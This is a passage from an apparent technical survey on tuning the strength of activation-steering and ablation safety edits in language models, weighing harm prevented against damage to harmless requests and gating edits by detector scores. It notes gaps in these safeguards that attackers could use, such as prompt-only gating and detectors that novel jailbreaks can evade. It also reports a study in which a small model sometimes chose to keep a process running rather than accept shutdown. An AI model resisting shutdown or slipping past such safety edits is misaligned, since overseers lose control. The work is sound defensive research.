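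Errors in M, the loss from a miss, do more damage because the best strength is proportional to M. An operator who set M to 50 when the true value was 100 would choose a strength of 0.27 for the flagged requests and incur a loss of 3.49 instead of 3.21. If M were 187 or more, full ablation would be best for these requests.

### Shapes that favour all or nothing

The best strength here is between 0 and 1 because of the shapes of the two curves. Suppose the benign cost were 4s instead of 4s². Each step up in strength would then prevent the same amount of harm and add the same benign cost as the step before it, so if the first step were worth taking, the rest would be too. The best strength would always be 0 or 1, switching at the old threshold of 4.04%.

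Partial strength does even worse when the benefit appears only near full strength. If the edit stops 0.95s⁴ of harmful answers, half strength stops only 6% of them but still causes a loss of 1 on benign requests. At a 4.3% chance of harm, half strength has the highest expected loss of the three options, at 5.01, compared with 4.31 for doing nothing and 4.04 for ablating.

The benefit can also be S-shaped, with little effect at first, a steep rise around half strength, and little further gain. The last row below uses a curve that stops 7% of harmful answers at quarter strength, 47.5% at half, 88% at three quarters and 95% at full strength. (It is a logistic curve with steepness 10, centred on 0.5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 95%.)

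| Harmful answers stopped | Benign cost | Best strength at p = 1% | At 4.3% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95s | 4s² | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.95s | 4s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95s⁴ | 4s² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S-shaped | 4s² | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

With the S-shaped benefit, the best strength stays close to 0 until the chance of harm reaches about 2%, then jumps to 0.56 and rises slowly. Full ablation is best only when the chance of harm exceeds 56%, because the last quarter of the strength range adds nearly half the loss on benign requests and stops few extra harmful answers.

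Full ablation has the same effects in all four rows, so an operator who has tested only full ablation can't tell which row applies and could misjudge the best strength badly.

### Where the shapes come from

An early mathematical account of these curves came from Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They score a model's behaviour from −1 (always misaligned) to 1 (always aligned). If the unsteered model scores b, they prove that adding steering vectors of size r gives a score of at least

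tanh(kr + arctanh(b)).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, arctanh is its inverse, and k depends on how cleanly the steering separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. The formula means that each unit of r multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(2k). With k = 1, a model that starts with 50% aligned answers reaches at least 88% after one unit. A model that starts at 1% reaches at least 7% after one unit, 36% after two, 80% after three and 97% after four.

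Harmful requests start near the bottom of the S, where a weak edit may achieve little, because the unedited model would answer them harmfully. But the dose curve is an average over many requests. If the strengths at which requests switch to a safe answer are spread evenly across the range, the average is close to a straight line. If all the requests switch at about the same strength, the average is S-shaped too. The straight line in the running example is therefore plausible, but an operator has to check it.

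For helpfulness, Wolf and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. In its tightest form, for a model that was right with probability P before steering, the limit is

P / (P + (1 − P)(1 + cr²)),

where c measures how much noise the steering adds to unrelated answers. With P at 60% and c at 0.125, which is inside the range they fitted, the limit falls to 57% at r = 1, 50% at r = 2 and 33% at r = 4. The loss is roughly quadratic at first, so small doses have a low minimum cost.

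The proofs assume that the injected vectors add up, in the last layer, to a change that separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, and that their effect on unrelated answers is random. Both assumptions are strong. Wolf and colleagues conclude that injecting small vectors is efficient, because alignment improves linearly with vector size while helpfulness falls only quadratically. The theory doesn't fully support this conclusion, because an upper limit on helpfulness guarantees some damage but doesn't rule out more. Their measurements support it better, since vectors of size 2.5 were enough to change the sign of the behaviour score on two versions of Llama 2 13B, with a moderate loss of accuracy on MMLU.

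*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, published at ICML 2026, analyzes a simpler model in more detail. In this model, every token belongs to exactly one concept, every context contains tokens from only one concept, and training has reproduced the data's probabilities exactly. The steering vector is a difference of averages. Under these assumptions, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each possible next token by e^(αm), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here m is the token's log-odds, which measures how much more likely the token is in texts with the concept than in texts without it.

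Suppose a model is about to begin its reply to a harmful request, and a developer steers it towards refusal. Let m be 0 for "Sure", 1 for "However" and 2 for "Sorry".

| Steering strength | "Sure" | "However" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |

As the strength increases, the probability of "sorry" follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of "however" rises and then falls. The paper proves that most tokens follow the second pattern. For the concept as a whole, the theory predicts an S-shaped increase in probability.

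Cross-entropy, the standard score for how badly a model predicts text, measures the damage. Near zero strength, it rises in proportion to α², because a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of cross-entropy, where the slope is zero. Doubling a small α therefore roughly quadruples the damage. The size of the rise also depends on the vector, and is larger when m varies a lot among the tokens that the model would normally consider.

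At very high strengths, the damage levels off. Real models rescale their activations, so a huge added vector dominates everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness" and "ecstatic", whatever the user had asked.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models. To estimate how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used another model to judge them. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. The damage curves had the predicted shape in every model. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, but they deviated at some strengths because punctuation became the most likely next token and the output became incoherent.

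Both theories analyse only added vectors, but the valley argument probably applies to ablation too. Scaling a feature down is equivalent to changing the weights of the next layer, and training has already brought the weights to a point where small changes bring no improvement. Benign cost should then grow roughly as s² for weak edits, as in the running example. This may not hold at full ablation, since removing a feature completely may not count as a small change. Cross-entropy is also a poor stand-in for benign cost, because a model can predict text slightly worse without changing any of its answers until the edit is strong enough to change one.

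### What happens when a component is removed gradually

There is less direct evidence about partial removal, and it doesn't come from safety features. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, had to choose the right name to complete a sentence. The researchers turned down a set of attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens) in four equal steps.

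| Share of the heads' output removed | Model's preference for the right name | Share of the total loss | Increase in backup heads' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 2.502 | 36% | 4% |
| 50% | 2.441 | 63% | 8% |
| 75% | 2.398 | 82% | 11% |
| 100% | 2.357 | 100% | 15% |

The first quarter of the removal has the largest effect, so this curve bends the opposite way from one with a late benefit. Other heads that can do the same job increase their output as the removal proceeds, which may explain why later steps do less. If harm prevention followed this curve, half strength would stop about 60% of harmful answers in the running example instead of 47.5%, making partial edits look even better. But even complete removal reduced the model's preference by only 9%, so this dose curve describes a component that the model could largely do without.

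Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how later parts of a model respond to changes in neurons, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons gradually from their normal value, through a neutral midpoint, to the value they would have on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of the 81 later directions that the neurons could affect, 68 responded in a reliably graded way, and 52 of those pushed against the change. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three doses, or sizes of change, predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of the response range. The responses flattened out when the neurons were moved past the opposite value.

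In both studies, compensation builds up gradually as the intervention gets stronger, with no sign of a backup that switches on only when the original is completely gone. That removes one possible argument for always stopping short of full ablation.

In the same experiment, setting a neuron to zero, or to its average over a dataset, removed different amounts of the true-or-false signal on different prompts, so a strength of 1 does not correspond to a fixed amount of removal. Ahmad and colleagues measure the amount removed against the natural difference between two matched prompts. A safety team could do the same with harmful and harmless versions of a request.

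### Different behaviours, different curves

The idea that one range of strengths might suit many features comes from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, using nine strengths from −20 to 20. For every feature, general knowledge scores held up between −5 and 5, which the researchers called the steering "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range. But if the nine strengths were evenly spaced, they were 5 apart, so the safe limit for any given feature could have been anywhere from 5 to 10.

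Steering inside the sweet spot also had side effects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, though the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. Stable scores on a knowledge test don't rule out such side effects. Anthropic added a fixed amount of each feature and listed scaling and zeroing as methods to try later, so the study doesn't compare soft and hard removal.

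Later work found much less uniformity. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including pirate speech, personality traits, deception and imitations of Marie Curie. As strength increased, the behaviour usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering. The rise and fall differs from the S-shaped curve in the theory, probably because a judge can't recognise a personality in text that no longer makes sense.

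Bas and Novak found no useful relationship for predicting the right strength from the vector alone. The distance between the positive and negative examples used to make a vector had a correlation of −0.05 with how well steering worked. Their accounts of which behaviours respond best are also hard to reconcile, so it is safer to conclude only that behaviours differ. One part of the paper reports that personality traits peak lower than personas such as the pirate, while another gives personality traits an average score of 91 and personas 67.

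Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, sorted 53 traits by how they changed with steering strength in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Some traits were already strong without steering and hardly changed, including all nine traits of a good working agent, such as resourcefulness. Others started low and rose with steering, with hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy among the most responsive. A few did not respond, or the standard method could not produce a vector for them. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest setting raised general personality and style traits by an average of 21 points out of 100, and agent traits by 4.

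These studies mostly increase behaviours, whereas an edit to a harm-promoting feature reduces one, so their results may not carry over. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that negative strengths suppressed traits. It also reports a ceiling for traits such as dependability, which training had already pushed close to their maximum. Suppression has a similar limit, because if the unedited model rarely shows a harmful behaviour on some class of requests, no strength can reduce it much further there.

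A steering strength chosen for one model doesn't transfer to another. For one steering method, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* uses recommended strengths of 3 to 4 on Mistral-7B, 4 to 6 on Llama-3.1-8B, 13 to 16 on Qwen2.5-7B and 20 to 23 on Falcon-7B. Raising the strength of that method on the Mistral and Llama models sharply reduced the quality of their answers, while another method often did better on the same test at higher strengths.

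### Controls that behave like switches

Some controls have almost no middle range. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) make a model pay more attention to its instructions by multiplying some of the numbers that attention heads use to match tokens. Increasing the multiplier produced nearly the full effect almost at once, probably because attention exponentiates match scores to turn them into weights. They got smooth control by increasing the number of layers that received the edit instead.

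They measured how far the edit shifted the model's activations and did not test harmful behaviour. Still, a developer who finds that half strength has the same effect as full strength, or no effect, should check whether another control, such as the number of layers or tokens edited, changes the effect more gradually.

Kang and Kim's method also adjusts itself at every token. It accepts the steered model's most likely token only if the unsteered model gave that token at least a set fraction of the probability it gave its own most likely token. Otherwise, it halves the number of edited layers and tries again. This check is effective against oversteering. On mathematics problems with a required answer format, an older method raised formatting accuracy from 79% to 99% but cut correct answers from 83% to 48%. Kang and Kim's method reached the same formatting accuracy with 87% of answers correct.

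However, the check would be risky in a safety edit because it would block refusals on the requests where the model is most likely to comply. With the fraction set to one half, which did best in their tests, a model that gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 1% could never begin its reply with "Sorry", no matter how strong the steering was.

### From a sweep to a setting

The operator can't determine the best strength in advance from theory or from the vector, so they have to measure how the intervention's effects change with strength. They need a set of requests that the unedited model answers harmfully and a sample of ordinary harmless traffic. They run both at several strengths, say 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and record the share of harmful answers stopped and how much worse the responses to harmless requests get on average.

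*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* recommends finding the strength at which the model clearly degenerates, for example when its output hardly depends on the prompt, and searching only below it. For removal, the search stops at a strength of 1, but degeneration can begin below that. The operator should look for degeneration on harmless requests, because gibberish in reply to a harmful request counts as harm prevented and inflates the benefit curve.

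The operator can then fit a smooth curve to each set of measurements. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer formulas for both. They give the model a prompt with two matched answers, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures preference for the behaviour, and their sum measures whether the model still finds any sensible answer likely. Both formulas contain a decay factor,

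D = (1 + (x − x₀)²/L)^(−q),

where x is the steering strength, x₀ is the strength at which activations look most natural, and L and q set how quickly quality decays. The log-odds of a sensible answer are a constant times D plus another constant. The log-odds of the target behaviour are (ax + b)D + c, so they rise in a straight line at first, then bend and level off.

The fits are very close. On two models and three sets of behaviours, including power-seeking, the curves usually explained more than 95% of the variation. But the preference formula has six adjustable numbers for each direction of steering, and so flexible a curve would fit many smooth shapes. It also needs far more than five measurements. Xu and colleagues mostly studied attributes such as sentiment and style, and describe safety-critical content as largely unexplored. With only a few strengths, an S-shaped curve for harm and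 a quadratic for benign cost are probably enough, and it is often sufficient to compute the expected cost at each strength tested. Here is an invented sweep of a different edit, with a miss still costing 100 and a 4.3% chance of harm:

| Strength | Harmful answers stopped | Benign cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 4.31 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.2 | 4.07 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.9 | 2.58 |
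| 0.75 | 88% | 2.2 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 95% | 4.0 | 4.04 |

Half strength has a slightly lower expected cost than three-quarter strength, but the difference is too small to decide between them. If the operator tested 200 harmful requests, the 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which shifts the expected cost by 0.15. The choice should then depend on whether the cost assigned to a miss is more likely to be too low or too high. If the true cost were 150, three-quarter strength would be clearly better (2.88 against 3.45), and if it were 70, half strength would be (2.07 against 2.47).

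Researchers more often set a quality budget. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), researchers testing a refusal edit on OLMo 3 7B tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and chose the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's original capability score. The best strength could easily lie between these values, which are a factor of ten apart. Like a ceiling on misses, a quality budget also implies a cost for a miss. In the running example, a budget that limits the benign cost to 1 fixes the strength at 0.5. For flagged requests, that is the best strength only if a miss costs about 94 at a base rate of 1 in 2,000, or about 468 at 1 in 10,000.

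Poor results at full strength can be a reason to look for a cleaner edit before lowering the strength. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) tuned each steering method for steering success alone and measured usefulness afterwards. A redesigned method called SKOP kept over 95% of the original effect and lost less than 10% of usefulness, while the other methods lost much more. If a similar redesign of the edit in the running example kept 95% of its effect and halved its benign cost, the best strength for the flagged requests would rise from 0.53 to 1, and their expected cost would drop from 3.21 to 2.33.

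The operator should repeat this process for each type of harm, because both the weight given to a miss and the curves can change. With the running example's curves and a 4.3% chance of harm, the best strength is 0.05 if a miss has a weight of 10, and 1 if the weight is 1,000. As for the curves, *Palette* (2026) reports that raising the strength past 2.5 made results worse for violence but not for hate or disinformation.

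Repeating the sweep is practical for a company, if not always for a small research group. Zeng and colleagues needed about 13 hours on one graphics processor for each trait, covering five layers and six strengths. They could often skip the sweep, because measurements of the unsteered model alone predicted the result for 92% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88% in gpt-oss-20b. A safety team could likewise first measure how often the unedited model answers each type of request harmfully, then sweep only where there is enough harm to prevent.

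## Intervening only on suspicious inputs

The best strength for a request depends on p, its probability of harm, but a detector produces only a score. Published gates turn that score into an edit in very different ways, and few estimate p or consider how bad each kind of error is.

### An on/off gate

CAST, the method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, uses a condition direction to detect harmful prompts and a refusal direction to change the answer. The condition direction is computed from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. At one layer, CAST measures how closely the activation aligns with this direction. If the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold, CAST adds the refusal direction at a fixed strength to every later token; otherwise, it changes nothing.

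A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. Developers can combine several conditions, each with its own threshold, so a model refuses hate speech and legal advice but nothing else. They can also reverse a condition, so a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the original implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, which saves computing time. A prompt that looks innocent can therefore lead to a harmful answer without triggering the edit.

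With CAST, the small open model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of 450 harmful test prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of 500 harmless ones, up from 1.0%. That looks excellent, but it may not be good enough for ordinary traffic. If a miss costs 100 and a needless refusal costs 10, CAST saves about 64 per harmful request and loses 0.14 per harmless one, so it pays only if more than about 1 request in 460 is harmful. (The loss comes from just seven extra refusals, so the true break-even point could be quite different.)

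CAST uses the threshold with the highest F1 on a training set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. When scores are calibrated, F1 peaks at a threshold equal to half the best achievable F1, so a detector with a best F1 of 0.95 would trigger intervention at a score of 47.5%. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, that score corresponds to a 0.045% chance of harm, about a ninetieth of the 4.04% at which ablation becomes worthwhile in the running example.

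The threshold should also be lower for a softer edit. In the running example, half-strength attenuation is worth applying above 2.06%. The best strength depends in turn on the gate. *PatchBench* (2026) ran CAST with a strength tuned for steering without a gate. An ungated edit acts on every request, so its best strength can be much lower. In the running example, the best strength is 0.006 for all requests together and 0.53 for flagged ones.

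A gate can also wrongly flag a whole subject. In *AlphaSteer*'s tests, three models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems where the unedited models scored between 44% and 96%. *AlphaSteer* attributes this to the gate classifying the problems as malicious prompts. Tuning for F1 can't prevent this error if the tuning prompts contain little mathematics.

### Learning how hard to push

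*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength of its intervention from one input to the next. It measures each input's position along two directions. The rejection direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmful prompts that it refused. The harmfulness direction separates harmful prompts that the model answered from harmless prompts that it answered.

To set the strength of the refusal push, harmful prompts that the model had answered were each steered at various strengths, and the strength that produced a refusal was recorded. The required strength rose almost linearly with a prompt's distance from the refusal end, so a line fitted to these results gives the strength for any new input. A second line, fitted to harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused, gives the strength of a push towards compliance along the harmfulness direction.

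Much of the protection for harmless requests comes from the compliance push. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmless inputs received an average refusal push of 0.08 to 0.09, no lower than the 0.08 for one type of jailbreak. But they also received a compliance push of 0.22 to 0.32, while that jailbreak received only 0.01. Removing the compliance push hardly changed the defence against jailbreaks, but it reduced the share of safe but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered from 98% to 74%.

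Neither line estimates the probability of harm, p, but the refusal line estimates the strength at which a request switches from an answer to a refusal. If an operator knew that strength exactly, the only choice would be between using it and making no edit, because a weaker edit would do damage without preventing harm and a stronger one would do extra damage for no gain. With the running example's benign cost of 4s², the edit would be justified above a 0.36% chance of harm for a request that switches at 0.3, and above 3.1% for one that switches at 0.9. The operator still needs p to make that decision, so the refusal line complements a calibrated detector but can't replace it.

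### A map that spares harmless activations

AlphaSteer uses a learned matrix instead of a separate detector. At each chosen layer, it multiplies the activation by this matrix and adds the result to the activation. The matrix is learned so that the result is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones.

The method first collects activations from many harmless prompts and finds the directions along which they have almost no component (roughly, their null space). The matrix responds only to these directions, so a typical harmless activation produces almost no output. The method then fits the matrix by least squares so that the part of each malicious activation along these directions produces the refusal direction.

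Suppose activations have three numbers, and the third is always 0 for harmless prompts and about 2 for malicious ones. The matrix can then add the refusal direction r multiplied by half the third number. The harmless activation (10, 5, 0) is unchanged, (10, 5, 2) receives all of r, and an ambiguous activation, (10, 5, 1), receives half of r. Since the map is linear, an activation whose third number is −2 would receive −r, which pushes it away from refusal. Real harmless activations have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so the researchers treat the smallest components as zero. The matrix is not guaranteed to leave activations unchanged for harmless prompts unlike the ones they collected.

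AlphaSteer lowers the benign cost instead of estimating p. If that cost were low enough, the operator could leave the edit on for every request. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, stopping 95% of harmful answers lowers the expected cost by 0.0475 per request, so the benign cost would have to be below about 0.05, compared with 4 for ablation in the running example. On safe prompts that sound dangerous, AlphaSteer reduced the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 92.4% to 91.2%. At 10 per needless refusal, that is a cost of 0.12 per prompt. The cost should be lower on ordinary prompts, but an operator would need to test about 600 of them and see no extra refusals to be fairly sure it is below 0.05.

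### Scaling the edit for each token

DSAS, the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, uses a probe's output directly as the gate. For each layer, the researchers average the activations over each of 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, compress each average to five numbers, and train a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. Without the compression, each average would contain so many numbers that a classifier could separate the 64 examples by luck. When the model runs, each layer's probe scores every token, and a token that scores 0.8 gets 80% of the edit.

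In one test, researchers steered a model away from bananas and then gave it the opening of a fairy tale. Two of the three ungated edits made the model write about computer code. With DSAS, it continued the story, even at double the overall steering strength.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that the probe's confidence is well calibrated on held-out toxicity data. But a probability still has to be converted into an intervention strength, and the output of a probe trained on balanced data also needs correcting for the base rate. The table compares this output with the running example's best strength at two base rates.

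| Probe's output, used by DSAS as the strength | Best strength at 1 in 2,000 | Best strength at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 1 |

When harm is rare, DSAS edits doubtful requests far too strongly. If every harmless request had an output of 0.1, the damage would be 0.04 per request, which would cancel most of the 0.0475 saved by stopping 95% of harmful answers. Correcting the output for the base rate and still using it as the strength would make the edits too weak. A flagged request with a 4.3% chance of harm would have 4.3% of the feature removed, when the best strength would remove 53%. The operator therefore needs to convert the output to a probability, and then convert that probability to a strength.

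If a layer's probe can't tell toxic text from harmless text, its outputs stay near 0.5 and every token receives about half the edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this an advantage because the method then acts like ordinary ungated steering. No edit would be better for an operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless, and the operator can get this by using their option to skip any layer whose probe falls below a chosen accuracy.

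*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* describes a gate that compares each prompt with a reference set and fades out the edit if the prompt is unusual. If the fading starts at the 90th percentile of unfamiliarity, a prompt at the 95th receives half the edit and one beyond every reference prompt receives none. A simpler version, tested with four steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B, kept scores on mathematics and general knowledge close to unedited levels but gave up 1.8 to 4.5 points on truthfulness, the target task. The gate is a sensible way to protect harmless requests, but it would be dangerous as the only gate in a safety system, because a new kind of jailbreak would also be unfamiliar and could escape the edit.

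### Scaling the edit for each neuron

Fereidouni and colleagues also choose which of an activation's numbers, which they call neurons, to edit. Their method, GAPS, adds two gates to CAST or DSAS. The first permanently excludes neurons whose values hardly differ between toxic and non-toxic text. The second runs at every token. It models each neuron's values with two bell curves, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text, and allows an edit to a neuron only if its current value fits the toxic curve better.

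They compared methods under fixed limits on capability loss. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) could rise by at most 5%, and the average probability of the right answer on MMLU could fall by at most 3%. Within these limits, DSAS alone reduced toxic continuations from Gemma-3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%. Adding the per-token neuron gate lowered the rate to 1.26%, and adding both gates lowered it to 0.48%. On Qwen-3 1.7B the improvement was smaller, from 4.06% with DSAS alone to 2.32% with both gates, and the per-token gate alone did better (1.86%). The researchers chose the best strength for each method from the same sweep they report, so all these figures probably make the methods look slightly better than they are.

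The per-token gate assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that an operator with mostly harmless traffic could assume a lower share of toxic text, but they have not tested this, and it could easily make the gate miss most toxic text. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on non-toxic text and 4 on toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1. If the gate assumes equal shares, it edits the neuron when its value is above 3. A single neuron is weak evidence, so if the gate assumes that only 1 in 2,000 texts is toxic, the value would have to exceed 6.8, which happens on only about 1 in 400 toxic readings. The correction for the base rate probably belongs in the gate that controls the whole edit.

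### Choosing when in an answer to act

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) fixes the strength of the edit and the share of tokens that may receive it, then compares ways of choosing the tokens. One gate edits the tokens whose activations are furthest from the desired behaviour. It doesn't take earlier tokens into account, so it treats a momentary dip and a steady drift alike. The other gate, CLABS, keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short of the desired behaviour. The larger the current and recent shortfalls, the more likely CLABS is to edit the next token it processes.

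With the smallest budgets, these gates changed behaviour two to three times as much as editing random tokens did. With about half the tokens edited, CLABS achieved around 90% of the full effect in tests that made models write fearfully or sadly. Choosing when to edit can also greatly reduce the harm to performance on ordinary inputs. Applying a toxicity edit to half the tokens raised perplexity on ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 23.9, while applying it to every token raised it to 41.2.

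A gate that reacts to its own effects could oscillate, because each edit improves the score, which switches the next edit off. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS settles if its reactions are weak enough, assuming that each edit shifts the next token's score by a fixed average amount. For example, if 80% of a token's deviation carries over to the next token, the reaction to the current token should correct at most 80% of the shortfall. The proof covers only cases where the chance of an edit stays strictly between 0 and 1, but a safety gate should bring that chance to 0 on a clearly harmless answer.

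Editing a fixed share of tokens allows a fair comparison but is a poor safety policy. If all answers are equally long, 1 in 2,000 is harmful, and a gate edits 20% of all tokens, then at least 99.75% of the edited tokens are in harmless answers. A timing gate would be more useful inside answers that another gate has already flagged, where it could make false alarms less damaging.

### The least strength that satisfies a probe

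Some methods apply the smallest edit that brings a probe's output to a target. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use an existing rule of this kind. As an activation moves along a linear probe's direction, the probe's log-odds change in a straight line, so the size of the push is

(target log-odds − current log-odds) / (length of the probe's weight vector).

Suppose the probe gives a 95% chance of harm, which is a log-odds of 2.94. The target is 10%, or −2.20, and the probe's weight vector has a length of 0.5. The rule then moves the activation 10.3 units away from harm. If the probe's output is already below 10%, the rule does nothing. The rule is therefore a cap that the operator sets as a probability.

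The rule's weakness is that it can lower the probe's score without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a harmful feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the third number in the activation also happens to be high on harmful prompts, perhaps because they are long. A probe that uses only the third number could detect harm very well. The rule would then lower that number until the probe's score fell to 10%, leaving the harmful feature at full strength. The new score is also no evidence that the edit worked, because the rule adjusts the activation until it reaches that score.

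*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) checks the model's answer instead. In its scenarios, this very small model chooses between accepting a shutdown and keeping a process running. If a detector flags a shutdown scenario and the model chooses to keep the process running, the procedure tries five steering strengths in increasing order and accepts the first that changes the choice without moving much probability away from the two valid answers. If none does, the model's original answer stands.

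On 192 new scenarios, half of them about shutdown, the detector caught 75% of the shutdown cases, and 90% of its flags were correct. But the procedure changed the model's choice in only two shutdown scenarios, and in each only when the options appeared in one particular order. This count isn't a success rate, because the model needed no edit where it already accepted the shutdown. The procedure changed no decisions in the scenarios that weren't about shutdown, although eight of them set off the detector. An operator should therefore use the model's answers, rather than a probe, to measure the share of harm stopped. Checking answers before accepting an edit is easy with two options, but with long answers the operator would have to generate and judge several versions of each.

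### Checking whether a score is a probability

A detector is calibrated if its scores match what happens. Of all the requests that it scores at 4%, about 4% should lead to harm. To check this, the operator groups requests by score, labels a sample from each group, and compares the score with the share that is harmful. The labels should record whether the unedited model answers harmfully. Here is an invented check, with the running example's best strengths:

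| Score | Requests labelled | Harmful | Observed rate | Strength based on the score | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 19 | 0.95% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% | 1 | 1 |

The detector's scores are accurate at 1% and 8%, but requests that score 4% are actually harmful only 1.9% of the time. A graded gate would edit these requests at more than twice the best strength, which adds 0.28 to an expected cost of 1.69. An on/off gate for ablation would correctly leave them unedited, because 4% and 1.9% are both below its threshold of 4.04%. The on/off gate needs only a score that ranks requests correctly and a threshold in the right place, while a graded gate needs every score in the doubtful range to be right in order to apply the best strength.

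A random sample of traffic is unsuitable for this check because nearly every request in it would score close to zero. For the same reason, a single average calibration error can mislead. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, a detector that gave every request a score of 0.05% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling requests apart.

### When the base rate changes

Calibration also holds only at the base rate where the operator measured it. If the base rate changes while the threshold stays fixed, the right strength for a flagged input changes too. The last column shows the results of keeping the strength at 0.53.

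| Base rate | Chance of harm after a flag | Best strength | Expected cost at the best strength | Expected cost at 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 15% | 1 | 4.15 | 8.54 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.3% | 0.53 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.11 | 0.85 | 1.56 |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the unchanged edit is worse than doing nothing, which has an expected cost of 0.89. A threshold on a probe's output must also change with the base rate. For a probe trained on balanced data, the output that justifies ablation is 95.5% at 1 in 500, 98.8% at 1 in 2,000, and 99.8% at 1 in 10,000.

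Elkan's correction handles this once the operator knows the new base rate, but a change in the base rate is hard to notice. If harmful requests became four times as common, the share of requests flagged would rise only from 1.04% to 1.18%. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.13% would produce the same rise, but would call for a slightly weaker edit instead of a stronger one. The operator has to label some recent requests to find out which change has happened.

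### When a better detector settles the choice

Grading the strength of an edit helps only when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. In the running example, the best graded edit reduces expected loss by at most 0.96 per request compared with the better of ablating and doing nothing. The reduction is largest at a 4.04% chance of harm, falls to 0.06 at 1%, and is zero above 7.8%. An operator can estimate the benefit of a graded gate by counting the requests whose chance of harm is between about 1% and 7.8%.

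A detector with fewer false alarms moves flagged requests out of that range. The table gives total costs per million requests for detectors that each catch 90% of harmful requests, at a base rate of 1 harmful request in 2,000.

| Harmless requests flagged | Chance of harm after a flag | Ablate when flagged | Half strength when flagged | Best strength when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 47,230 | 38,620 | 38,572 |
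| 0.1% | 31% | 11,248 | 29,625 | 11,248 |
| 0.01% | 82% | 7,650 | 28,725 | 7,650 |

Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% reduces the total far more than any choice of strength does in the top row. At 0.1%, an on/off rule with full ablation is the best policy, and a graded gate would not improve on it. Strength still matters, since half strength would more than double the total. In the bottom row, 5,000 of the 7,650 comes from the 50 harmful requests that the detector never flags, so the next improvement should be to catch more of them.

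Having scores close to 0 and 1 doesn't prove that a detector is this good, because a poor detector can also give extreme scores to requests it misclassifies. One detector that Lan and colleagues tested gave scores near 0 to the attacks it missed. Before adopting an on/off rule, an operator should also label requests that score near 0, including attacks that people have written to get past the detector.

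## Measuring both errors and comparing methods

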